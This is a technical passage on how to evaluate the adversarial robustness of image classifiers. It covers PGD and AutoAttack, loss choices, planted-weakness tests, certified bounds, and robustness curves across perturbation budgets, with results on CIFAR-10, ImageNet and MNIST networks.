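An attack with large steps crosses the box quickly but can jump over a narrow peak in the loss, while one with small steps climbs the nearest peak and may never reach a higher one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100 on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 steps each. At every step size, the loss levelled off below the value reached by an attack with an adaptive step size.

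Changing the loss function can make a larger difference. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true class. Its gradient is

∇ₓL = the sum, over wrong classes i, of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y),

where z stands for the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. If the true class leads by 5, the probability of the next class is about 0.7%. Multiplying all scores by 60 changes no label, but the lead becomes 300 and the probability of the next class drops to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores as zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but a gradient of exactly zero gives no direction.

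Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Nearly all entries of its gradient were zero, and an attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective, and an attack using a different loss lowered accuracy to 41.16%.

The margin loss, z_max − z_y, doesn't vanish in this way, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

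DLR = −(z_y − z_max) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

If the true class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the difference of logits ratio is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. It becomes positive only when a wrong class scores higher than the true class.

The table gives average accuracies over 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The fixed-step attack is PGD with a step size of ε/4 and momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. It was usually the strongest of the fixed-step versions tested.

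| Attack | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Adaptive step size | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while adapting the step size lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses gave nearly the same average accuracy, but on individual networks, accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

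An untargeted run pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it can stall there even when it could have reached another. A targeted run pushes toward one chosen class, and the attacker repeats it for others. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation, whose robustness PGD had badly overestimated, targeted runs with the DLR loss lowered accuracy from 49.40% to 37.54%. On the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, they lowered it only from 46.03% to 44.28%. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image against five for the untargeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted runs did at least as well on seven of nine networks.

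### Why a plateau proves little

A common way to check an attack is to add steps until accuracy stops falling. This shows that more steps no longer help, but the attack may still be missing errors. Suppose an attacker may shift a single pixel by up to 8, the loss peaks at a shift of 5, and the model misclassifies the image only at shifts between 4.5 and 5.5. PGD with steps of 2 goes from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6, so it never finds the error however many steps it takes. Steps of 1 would land on 5.

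Doldo and colleagues noticed that PGD often gets caught in such cycles on real networks, though the cycles they saw were on the surface of the box, where the projection keeps pushing PGD back. With a fixed step size and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves. They therefore stop the attack as soon as it revisits a point. This gives exactly the same accuracy as running all 1,000 steps. It cut the number of steps by up to 96%, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks.

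If PGD is cycling on an image, more steps cannot make the attack succeed. Yet RobustBench lists lower accuracies for the same networks under AutoAttack than under PGD, with the largest difference in its CIFAR-100 table.

| Data and network | PGD, up to 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | Difference in points | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.01% | 59.53% | 2.48 | 46% |
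| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 57.58% | 1.47 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 56.66% | 2.95 | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 42.67% | 5.52 | 96% |

On the first network, PGD missed harmful perturbations for at least 248 of the 10,000 test images, no matter how long it ran. It can miss many more when training has masked the gradients, as the results for GAIRAT showed.

On four of five ImageNet networks, PGD came within one point of the leaderboard's accuracy. Stopping PGD when it starts to cycle is therefore a useful way to reduce the compute an evaluation needs, since an experimenter can run PGD first and then use slower attacks only on the images the network still classifies correctly.

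### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, so that evaluators would not have to choose a step size or a loss for each new network.

AutoAttack begins with an adaptive version of PGD called APGD, which maximises the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps. The step size starts at 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole box in one move. APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. The attack explores the box widely at first and searches a smaller region later. If it were jumping back and forth between two points, the step size would be halved, because at most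 every other step would raise the loss.

AutoAttack then runs APGD again with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes. Nine covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on datasets with more classes AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.

The boundary attack, called FAB, searches for the nearest error instead of trying to raise the loss as high as possible within the box. At each step, it calculates as if the boundary between the true class and a target class were flat. One such calculation would be enough for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, but a deep network's boundary curves, so FAB must repeat the calculation as it moves. The attack succeeds if it finds an error within a distance of ε. It also uses nine target classes, with 100 steps for each.

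The fourth attack is the gradient-free Square Attack, which checks the network's scores after each random change and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries.

An image that survives all four attacks has been through 1,900 steps of gradient-based search and the 5,000 queries. The program saves time by running each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones. Croce and colleagues show this with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a shortened version that has only the two APGD attacks. The network labels 46 of the clean images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy changes the label on 19 of these, and APGD with DLR changes one of the remaining 27, so accuracy falls from 92% to 54% and then to 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD.

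### Counting image by image

When the four attacks are combined, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose the network labels ten clean images correctly. One attack makes it mislabel images 1 to 4, and another makes it mislabel images 3 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but the combined accuracy is 40% because the network mislabels images 1 to 6 under at least one of them.

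Averaging the two accuracies or reporting the lower one would give 60% and ignore two images with known harmful perturbations. How much the second attack adds depends on how many of the same images both attacks break. If both had broken images 1 to 4, the combined accuracy would still be 60%, and if they had broken entirely different images, it would be 20%. It can therefore be worth running two attacks even if their accuracies are equal, especially if they search in different ways.

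The table shows how this works for four of the networks Croce and Hein tested. Bilateral adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation are published training methods for CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy the original paper reported.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
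| Plain adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

For bilateral adversarial training, FAB is the strongest single attack, but the other attacks break another 184 of the 10,000 images. On the network with Jacobian regularisation, FAB and Square Attack fail badly while both versions of APGD succeed. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is the strongest on the MNIST network. This suggests that even plain adversarial training with PGD can leave slightly misleading gradients, which weaken the other attacks.

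### Retesting published networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 were less accurate than their papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. They also tested nine randomised networks, whose output can vary between runs on the same image. All nine did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. The drops are not always exact, because some papers had used only part of the test set.

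Testing with AutoAttack changed the ranking of methods as well as their accuracies. Bilateral adversarial training had a reported adversarial accuracy more than 11 points higher than that of the plain adversarial training of 2017, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was almost 15 points lower.

The one deterministic network whose accuracy did not drop under AutoAttack scored 52.84%, three images more than the 52.81% reported in its own paper. The reported figure came from a form of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts. With enough steps and restarts, PGD can therefore match AutoAttack on some networks, but it takes much more computation.

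The comparison also shows why the attacks need to differ. For each attack, Croce and Hein found the network on which it fell furthest short of the best attack in the set. The gap was less than 12 points for APGD with the DLR loss, but 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. The 89-point gap came from a CIFAR-10 network that had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under two of the other attacks.

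### Where a fixed set of attacks fails

AutoAttack's settings are public and the same for every network, so a network can withstand all four attacks without being robust. This can happen unintentionally, because choosing designs by their AutoAttack accuracy favours those on which AutoAttack works poorly. An adaptive attack addresses this by using knowledge of the particular network, such as which component makes its gradients misleading.

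Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) give an extreme example in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small convolutional network, or front end, before an ordinary image classifier, then combined three such models by choosing one at random for each query. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the best combination was 74% accurate under AutoAttack's version for randomised models with Square Attack added, but only 5% accurate under an attack adapted to the front end. When the classifiers were also adversarially trained with a small budget, the two figures were 90.8% and 18.2%.

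Neither the front end nor the random choice alone stopped both kinds of attack. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 model with a front end to about 1%, and ordinary PGD reduced that of random combinations of clean-trained models without front ends to about 1% or 2%. When the two were combined, the front end thwarted the gradient attacks and the random choice disrupted Square Attack. The front end contained only standard, differentiable layers, so reading the architecture would not have revealed the problem.

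For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues accept only networks that are deterministic, generally have non-zero gradients and do not solve an optimisation problem for each image. They also invite adaptive evaluations, and the leaderboard has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the lowest accuracy known from any evaluation.

AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of even some networks that meet the rules. In the four cases below, researchers added a component to an existing adversarially trained network. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the neural ODE block is a layer that solves a differential equation.

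| Component added | Data | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four modified networks have higher accuracy than their originals under AutoAttack, but the adapted evaluations bring their accuracy below the originals'. For MeanSparse, evaluators gave APGD a substitute for the component's gradient. For the neural ODE block, they added perturbations computed on the original network. The AutoAttack results are therefore not good evidence that the components help. The table doesn't prove that they do harm either, because the original networks did not undergo an equally tailored attack, so their accuracies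 may be looser upper bounds.

AutoAttack has been much more reliable on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For 11 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, the original researchers had combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong classes one at a time. Adding MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image. The attacks are partly similar, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples, but nothing in these results suggests that they miss many.

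The choice of column changes which network ranks first on RobustBench. In April 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 was the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. The same network with MeanSparse was second at 73.10%, and a smaller network by Bartoldson's group was third at 71.59%. The list that came with RobustBench's software in May had the same order. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks the networks by AutoAttack alone and therefore names the MeanSparse version the most robust, at 75.28%. Bunzel also counts 98 robust networks on this leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, so it may not include the best methods of the past two years.

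### Planting a known weakness

Adding more attacks never shows that enough have been tried. An evaluator can instead test an attack by changing the network so that a harmful perturbation certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this separately for each test image.

The evaluator draws random points well inside the box around the image and others at a distance of exactly ε. The evaluator then replaces only the network's last layer and trains the new one to put the inner points, including the clean image, in one class and the outer points in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every outer point is an allowed perturbation that changes the label. Otherwise, the evaluator skips the image.

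The attack must then find such a perturbation on the modified network, using the same settings as in the original evaluation. Because nearly all the layers are unchanged, anything in them that interferes with the attack is still there. The evaluator also rescales the new layer so that its scores have the same range as the original layer's, since very large scores can make an attack fail on their own.

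A planted weakness doesn't test the attack if it is too easy to find, so the evaluator also tries random points in the box, about as many as the attack's queries to the network. If random guessing succeeds on most images, the attack's success is little evidence that it is strong. If random guessing rarely succeeds and the attack fails too, the evaluator cannot use the attack to distinguish a robust network from one with a known weakness.

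The paper applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The other two had no known break, but their evaluations turned out to have serious flaws, and stronger attacks then broke both. The stronger attacks passed the test, so passing it is possible. Most of the defences were already known to be weak, so 11 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often published evaluations fail.

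Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack could pass the test by ignoring the detector. A second test for these defences requires the attack to find a perturbation that the detector rejects. An attack that passes only one of the two tests has not properly accounted for the detector.

Failing the test discredits the evaluation but doesn't prove that the original network is vulnerable. Passing is limited evidence that the attack was strong enough, because the planted perturbations may be easier to find than the natural ones. The new network also has only two classes, so an attack may behave differently on it. The DLR loss can't be used without changes because it needs a third-highest score.

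### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network gives the right label and a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can change it. Robust accuracy can't be lower than this, nor higher than accuracy under an attack, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial test accuracy.

If the two outer figures are close, the attack has missed very little.

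One simple way to prove robustness is to track the range of values at each step of the network. Suppose a one-pixel image has the value x = 0.5 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, so x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes a = x and b = 1 − x, and its label is right when a + b − 0.7 is positive. Both a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their sum is at least 0.8. That makes a + b − 0.7 at least 0.1, so no allowed perturbation can change the label.

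If the network subtracts 0.9 instead of 0.7, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.1, and the proof fails. But a and b always add up to 1, so the true result is always 0.1 and the label is still safe. The calculation assumes a and b can both take their lowest values at once. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, which is why certified accuracy can be far below robust accuracy on networks not designed for these proofs.

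For networks trained for certification, the certified lower bound on robust accuracy can be very close to the upper bound found by attack. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The network's own paper had reported 96.38% under attack. If that figure referred to the same images, it was between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high. Square Attack was the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the best of the other three left accuracy at 94.88%.

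RobustBench includes a certified CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy at 8/255 lies in an even narrower range, between 32.24% and 32.64%, so AutoAttack misses harmful perturbations for at most 40 of the 10,000 test images. But this network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and its robust accuracy is less than half the leader's 73.71% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists no certified accuracy for the leader, so there is no comparable limit on how much too high that figure could be.

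## Why test at several adversary strengths?

Even an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would measure a classifier's robustness at only one budget. Researchers cover other budgets by plotting accuracy under attack against the budget ε, which gives a robustness curve.

### The robustness curve

For each image x, let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it, with r(x) = 0 if the classifier already mislabels the clean image. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

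R(ε) = the share of test images with r(x) > ε.

At ε = 0, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy. As ε grows, true adversarial accuracy can only fall or stay the same, because a larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

Suppose models A and B classify the same five images. The smallest perturbations that make the model mislabel each image have sizes 5, 6, 9, 9 and 9 for A, and 1, 2, 3, 12 and 14 for B, in units of 1/255. The table gives the number of images each model labels correctly under every perturbation within a given budget, in the same units.

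| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A leads by 5 images to 2 at a budget of 4 and by 3 to 2 at 8. The curves cross at 9, where A loses its last three images, and at 10 B leads by 2 to 0. A researcher would therefore call A more robust after testing only at 8, but B after testing only at 10. A stronger attack would not resolve this disagreement, because these figures are already exact.

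### One budget is a convention

The usual budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet are small enough to leave the true label unchanged, but so are many other budgets. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five sets of medical images at 4/255, which they describe as common for image data, and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget. Their images were 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10's, for which the usual budget is twice as large. Under attack, the adversarially trained networks had accuracies between 57% and 74%, and the ordinary ones at most 0.04%. This shows that adversarial training helped at 4/255, but not how quickly the advantage shrinks at larger budgets.

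*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting the whole robustness curve so that the analysis would not depend on a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that the choice of budget and norm can heavily bias a ranking of classifiers, and recommends curves as the standard tool for comparing them. It also finds that a suitable budget depends on the data.

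When two models' accuracy curves cross, an experimenter who picks the budget after seeing the results can make either model look more robust. Fixing several budgets in advance and reporting all of them prevents this. However, agreement across five budgets is much weaker evidence than agreement across five independent experiments, because the test images are the same and a model that misclassifies an image at one budget also misclassifies it at every larger one.

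### Beyond the training budget

A network may be robust only up to the budget used in its training. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, tested for this with 200-step PGD. An MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 had 98% clean accuracy and 91% accuracy under attack at 0.3, but only 15% at 0.4. They then trained a network already trained at 0.3 for five more epochs at 0.4. Its accuracy under attack was 94% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4, and its clean accuracy was unchanged.

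On CIFAR-10, the decline was more gradual. The table compares a network trained at 8/255 with two that were trained for five more epochs at a larger budget.

| Training budget | Clean | ε_test = 8/255 | ε_test = 16/255 | ε_test = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The sudden drop on MNIST may come from thresholding. According to Schmidt and colleagues, adversarially trained MNIST networks learn filters much like the fixed thresholding layer in their experiment. Such a filter may do little to protect a black pixel from perturbations larger than the filter's threshold. Testing only at 0.3 would not reveal the drop.

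Shaeiri and colleagues also calculated the best possible robust accuracy for two simplified problems, each with two equally common classes. In one, every pixel is pure black or white. Because rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5, the best robust accuracy equals the best clean accuracy up to that budget and then falls at once to one half. In the other, the images of each class scatter around a central image with noise of standard deviation σ, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. If the two central images are a distance D apart, the best robust accuracy is

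Φ((D/2 − ε)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D = 4 and σ = 1, this is 97.7% at ε = 0, 84.1% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 2. Some images always lie close to the boundary between the classes, so accuracy starts to fall at the smallest budgets. The shape of a curve therefore depends on the data as well as on the training, and a long flat stretch on MNIST is not in itself a sign of a weak attack.

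### When a treatment's effect depends on the budget

In the CIFAR-10 table, the extra training at 32/255 lowers accuracy by 25 points at a test budget of 8/255 but raises it by 6 points at 16/255 and by 15 at 32/255. Testing only at 8/255 would miss the gains, and testing only at 16/255 would miss the loss. The extra epochs also left out data augmentation, so these changes may not be due to the larger training budget alone. The network that scores 10% at 32/255 does no better there than a classifier that gives every image the same label.

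Very small and very large budgets can hide an effect altogether, so a comparison needs some budgets in between. In the example with five images, A and B both get every image right at a budget of 0 and every image wrong at a budget of 14.

The perturbation budget used in training can matter in the same way. In a 2022 comparison of one-step training methods, researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with plain FGSM and with a version that adds strong random noise to the image before the gradient step. They then tested each network with AutoAttack at the same budget used to train it.

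| Budget in training and testing | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 79.0% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with noise | 79.0% | 66.1% | 53.9% | 44.4% | 36.7% |

The noise makes practically no difference up to 6/255. At 8/255 it prevents catastrophic overfitting and raises adversarial accuracy by 44 points. Each column belongs to a different network, so these rows show how well a training method works at each budget and are not robustness curves. A robustness curve keeps the network fixed and varies only ε_test, so it shows how far that network's robustness extends.

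### Using large budgets to check the attack

Testing at several budgets also allows two checks on the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to verify that accuracy never rises as the budget grows, and to keep increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero.

The second check works because large budgets limit the robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can be robustly correct on images of only one class, which is at most 10% of CIFAR-10. With a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same label. On photographs, accuracy should get close to chance well before the budget reaches 0.5, since noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

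Shaeiri and colleagues applied this check to an MNIST network that they had trained first with a budget of 0.3 and then with 0.5. Its accuracy under the training attack at 0.5 was 80%. Robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit in the MNIST test images, so the attack overstated it by at least 68 points. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps lowered accuracy to 30%. A version that followed the gradient itself instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. This is still above 11%, so even this attack failed to find some harmful perturbations. The stronger attacks did not significantly change the accuracy of the network with a final training budget of 0.4.

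They then repeated the training at 0.5 with a stronger version of PGD that took 200 small steps. The new network's accuracy under that attack was 30%. They concluded that the first network had overfitted to a weak version of PGD, much as other networks overfit to FGSM.

Accuracy that rises with the attack budget is also a warning sign. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss peaks at a change of 4, FGSM would change the label with a budget of 4 but overshoot the peak and fail with a budget of 8. The FGSM-trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues also became more accurate as the budget increased, up to 8.

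An evaluator can correct such a curve by counting an image broken at strength 4 as broken at strength 8 too. This gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy and prevents the curve from rising. But it hides any rise in the original curve, which is a sign that the attack missed adversarial examples, so the evaluator should look at the original curve first.

Passing both checks is only weak evidence that the attack is effective. Harmful perturbations are much easier to find in a large box, so an attack may reduce the model's accuracy to zero there and still miss many of them at 8/255.

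### Choosing the training budget for a given test

An experimenter who plans to test at 8/255 must still choose a training budget. The 2022 comparison of one-step methods included networks trained at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, all tested at 8/255 under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The table lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. GradAlign, MultiGrad and ZeroGrad are other one-step methods.

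| Training method | ε_train = 8/255 | ε_train = 12/255 | ε_train = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 81.9% / 48.1% | 73.3% / 50.6% | 61.3% / 46.7% |
| FGSM with noise | 80.6% / 48.1% | 71.5% / 50.2% | 63.2% / 46.5% |
| MultiGrad | 82.3% / 47.3% | 75.3% / 50.0% | 71.4% / 0.0% |
| ZeroGrad | 82.6% / 47.1% | 78.1% / 46.4% | 75.4% / 45.6% |

The experimenters concluded that all four methods did best when the training and test budgets matched, counting both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On accuracy under attack alone, three of the four did better with a training budget of 12/255. Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, found that the largest ε_train they tried gave the highest accuracy under attack at almost every ε_test.

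The two findings rest on different criteria. Schmidt and colleagues chose the best network separately for each ε_test, so a loss of clean accuracy cost nothing. The effect of the criterion is easy to calculate. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the images, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

For FGSM with noise, raising ε_train from 8/255 to 12/255 lowers accuracy on clean images by 9.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.1. The change helps only if q is above about 81%. For the plain adversarial training that Dong and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points and raised accuracy under attack by 0.8, so q would have to be above 90%. Schmidt and colleagues' criterion corresponds to q = 100%.

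The training attacks differed as well. One-step training can collapse when the budget grows, as MultiGrad did at 16/255. Schmidt and colleagues trained with multi-step PGD, which is much less prone to collapse. On SVHN, they also added a larger network to cope with large perturbations. Even with multi-step training, a larger budget does not always help. The CIFAR-10 network with extra training at 32/255 had only 28% accuracy at 8/255, about half that of the network trained at 8/255 throughout.

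### Measuring a whole curve

PGD and AutoAttack work with a fixed budget, so the simplest way to draw a curve of accuracy against budget is to run them once for each budget. A binary search on each image needs fewer runs. With 15 budgets, the search starts at the eighth, continues with the smaller budgets if the attack succeeds and the larger ones if it fails, and finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds after four runs. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would also succeed at every larger one.

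A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed budget. It returns a distance d(x) for each image, and the share of images with d(x) > ε at each ε gives the whole curve from a single run. The attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so d(x) can be above r(x) but never below it, and the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one at every budget. If the attack returned 7 instead of 6 for model A's second image, the measured curve would be too high for budgets from 6 up to 7 and correct everywhere else.

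*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* warned in 2020 that such curves take a great deal of computation for the best classifiers and large datasets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this computation. For each norm, they combined up to four minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. One of the attacks is a version of AutoAttack's APGD that shrinks its search radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure. They built each combination in steps, adding either a new attack or a longer run of one already included, whichever tightened the curves most for the computation it required. They used 17 networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them.

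A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The largest combination of attacks uses 12,000 queries per image for a whole curve. On the 13 test networks, AutoAttack used up to 6,691 queries for a single ℓ∞ budget, so the curve takes less computation than two AutoAttack runs on the most demanding of them. At the standard budgets, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 29 of all 30 networks under ℓ2, but on only 13 of 30 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack's advantage under ℓ∞ averaged only 0.2 points on the test networks. All the attacks in the combinations use gradients, so gradient masking could weaken them all.

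Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new network, since more queries can only lower its curve and it would still be below at 12,000. But the established network's measured curve is also only an upper bound on its true curve, so the result doesn't prove which network is more robust.

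### How much rankings change

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks, with 1,000 test images for each, and ranked them by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two.

These numbers show that rankings are unstable, but not that the networks differ greatly. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. A change of less than two points could move a network four places within that group, and the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. Most of these networks were trained under ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 test was outside their threat model. The ImageNet result is more relevant to ordinary evaluations because all ten networks were trained and tested under the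 same norm.

The paper plots two pairs of networks whose curves cross beyond the standard budget. The table identifies each network by the lead author of the work that introduced it, and the "area score" summarises that network's whole curve.

| Norm and data | Network | Accuracy at the standard budget | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Wang | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| | Maini | 58.9% | 60.4% |
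| ℓ∞, ImageNet | Rodriguez-Munoz | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| | Chen | 45.3% | 74.1% |

In both pairs, one network leads by about 9 to 11 points at the standard budget but falls behind at larger budgets. These gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

Scionis and colleagues describe the ImageNet crossing as the only one they observed under ℓ∞, but their area scores suggest that other ℓ∞ curves cross too. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network by Gowal has 66.7% accuracy and one by Cui has 67.9%, yet Gowal's has the higher area score, 87.7% against 83.8%. That is possible only if Gowal's curve is above Cui's at some other budget. Cui's lead at 8/255 is just 12 images, however, and might not hold on a new sample.

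### Ranking by area

The area score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Defense Optimality Index, ranks models without requiring a choice of budget. It starts from the area under the measured curve. Each image adds to the curve's height only up to the distance at which the attack breaks it, so the area equals the average of these distances over all images. For models A and B, the averages are 38/5 = 7.6 and 32/5 = 6.4.

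The score then divides this area by that of an imaginary classifier that does as well on each image as whichever network in the comparison did best on it. If the distances for A and B are listed in the same order of images, the imaginary classifier has distances of 5, 6, 9, 12 and 14, which average 9.2. A therefore scores 7.6/9.2 = 83% and B scores 6.4/9.2 = 70%. A third model that did better than both on some images would lower both scores but could not change their order. Every score has the same denominator, so the models are ranked by average distance.

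An average can hide differences that a curve shows. A has the higher average, but at a budget of 10 it gets no images right and B gets two. If B's most robust image failed at 20 instead of 14, both models would average 7.6, yet at a budget of 4 A would still get all five images right and B only two. The Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen networks have almost the same area score but differ by nearly nine points at 4/255.

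Ranking networks by area also involves a choice of budgets, though a less visible one, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where even the imaginary classifier gets every image wrong. This range may include perturbations large enough to change what an image shows, and a few images that are very hard to break can raise a network's average considerably. Scionis and colleagues therefore advise anyone choosing between two networks to look at the curves as well and to consider which budgets matter for the intended use.

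## Does the result hold for kinds of perturbation not used in training?

A classifier that does well under a strong attack can still be vulnerable, either because the attack missed harmful perturbations inside the allowed set or because there are harmful perturbations outside it. Even an exact measurement of accuracy within the set doesn't reveal the ones outside. More steps, more restarts and better loss functions help only with missed perturbations, because an attack on the ℓ∞ box searches only inside that box. To test robustness outside it, an experimenter has to change the threat model.

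### Three norms on one image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The usual budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The table gives the size of four perturbations under each norm.

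| Perturbation | ℓ∞ (budget 0.031) | ℓ2 (budget 0.5) | ℓ1 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
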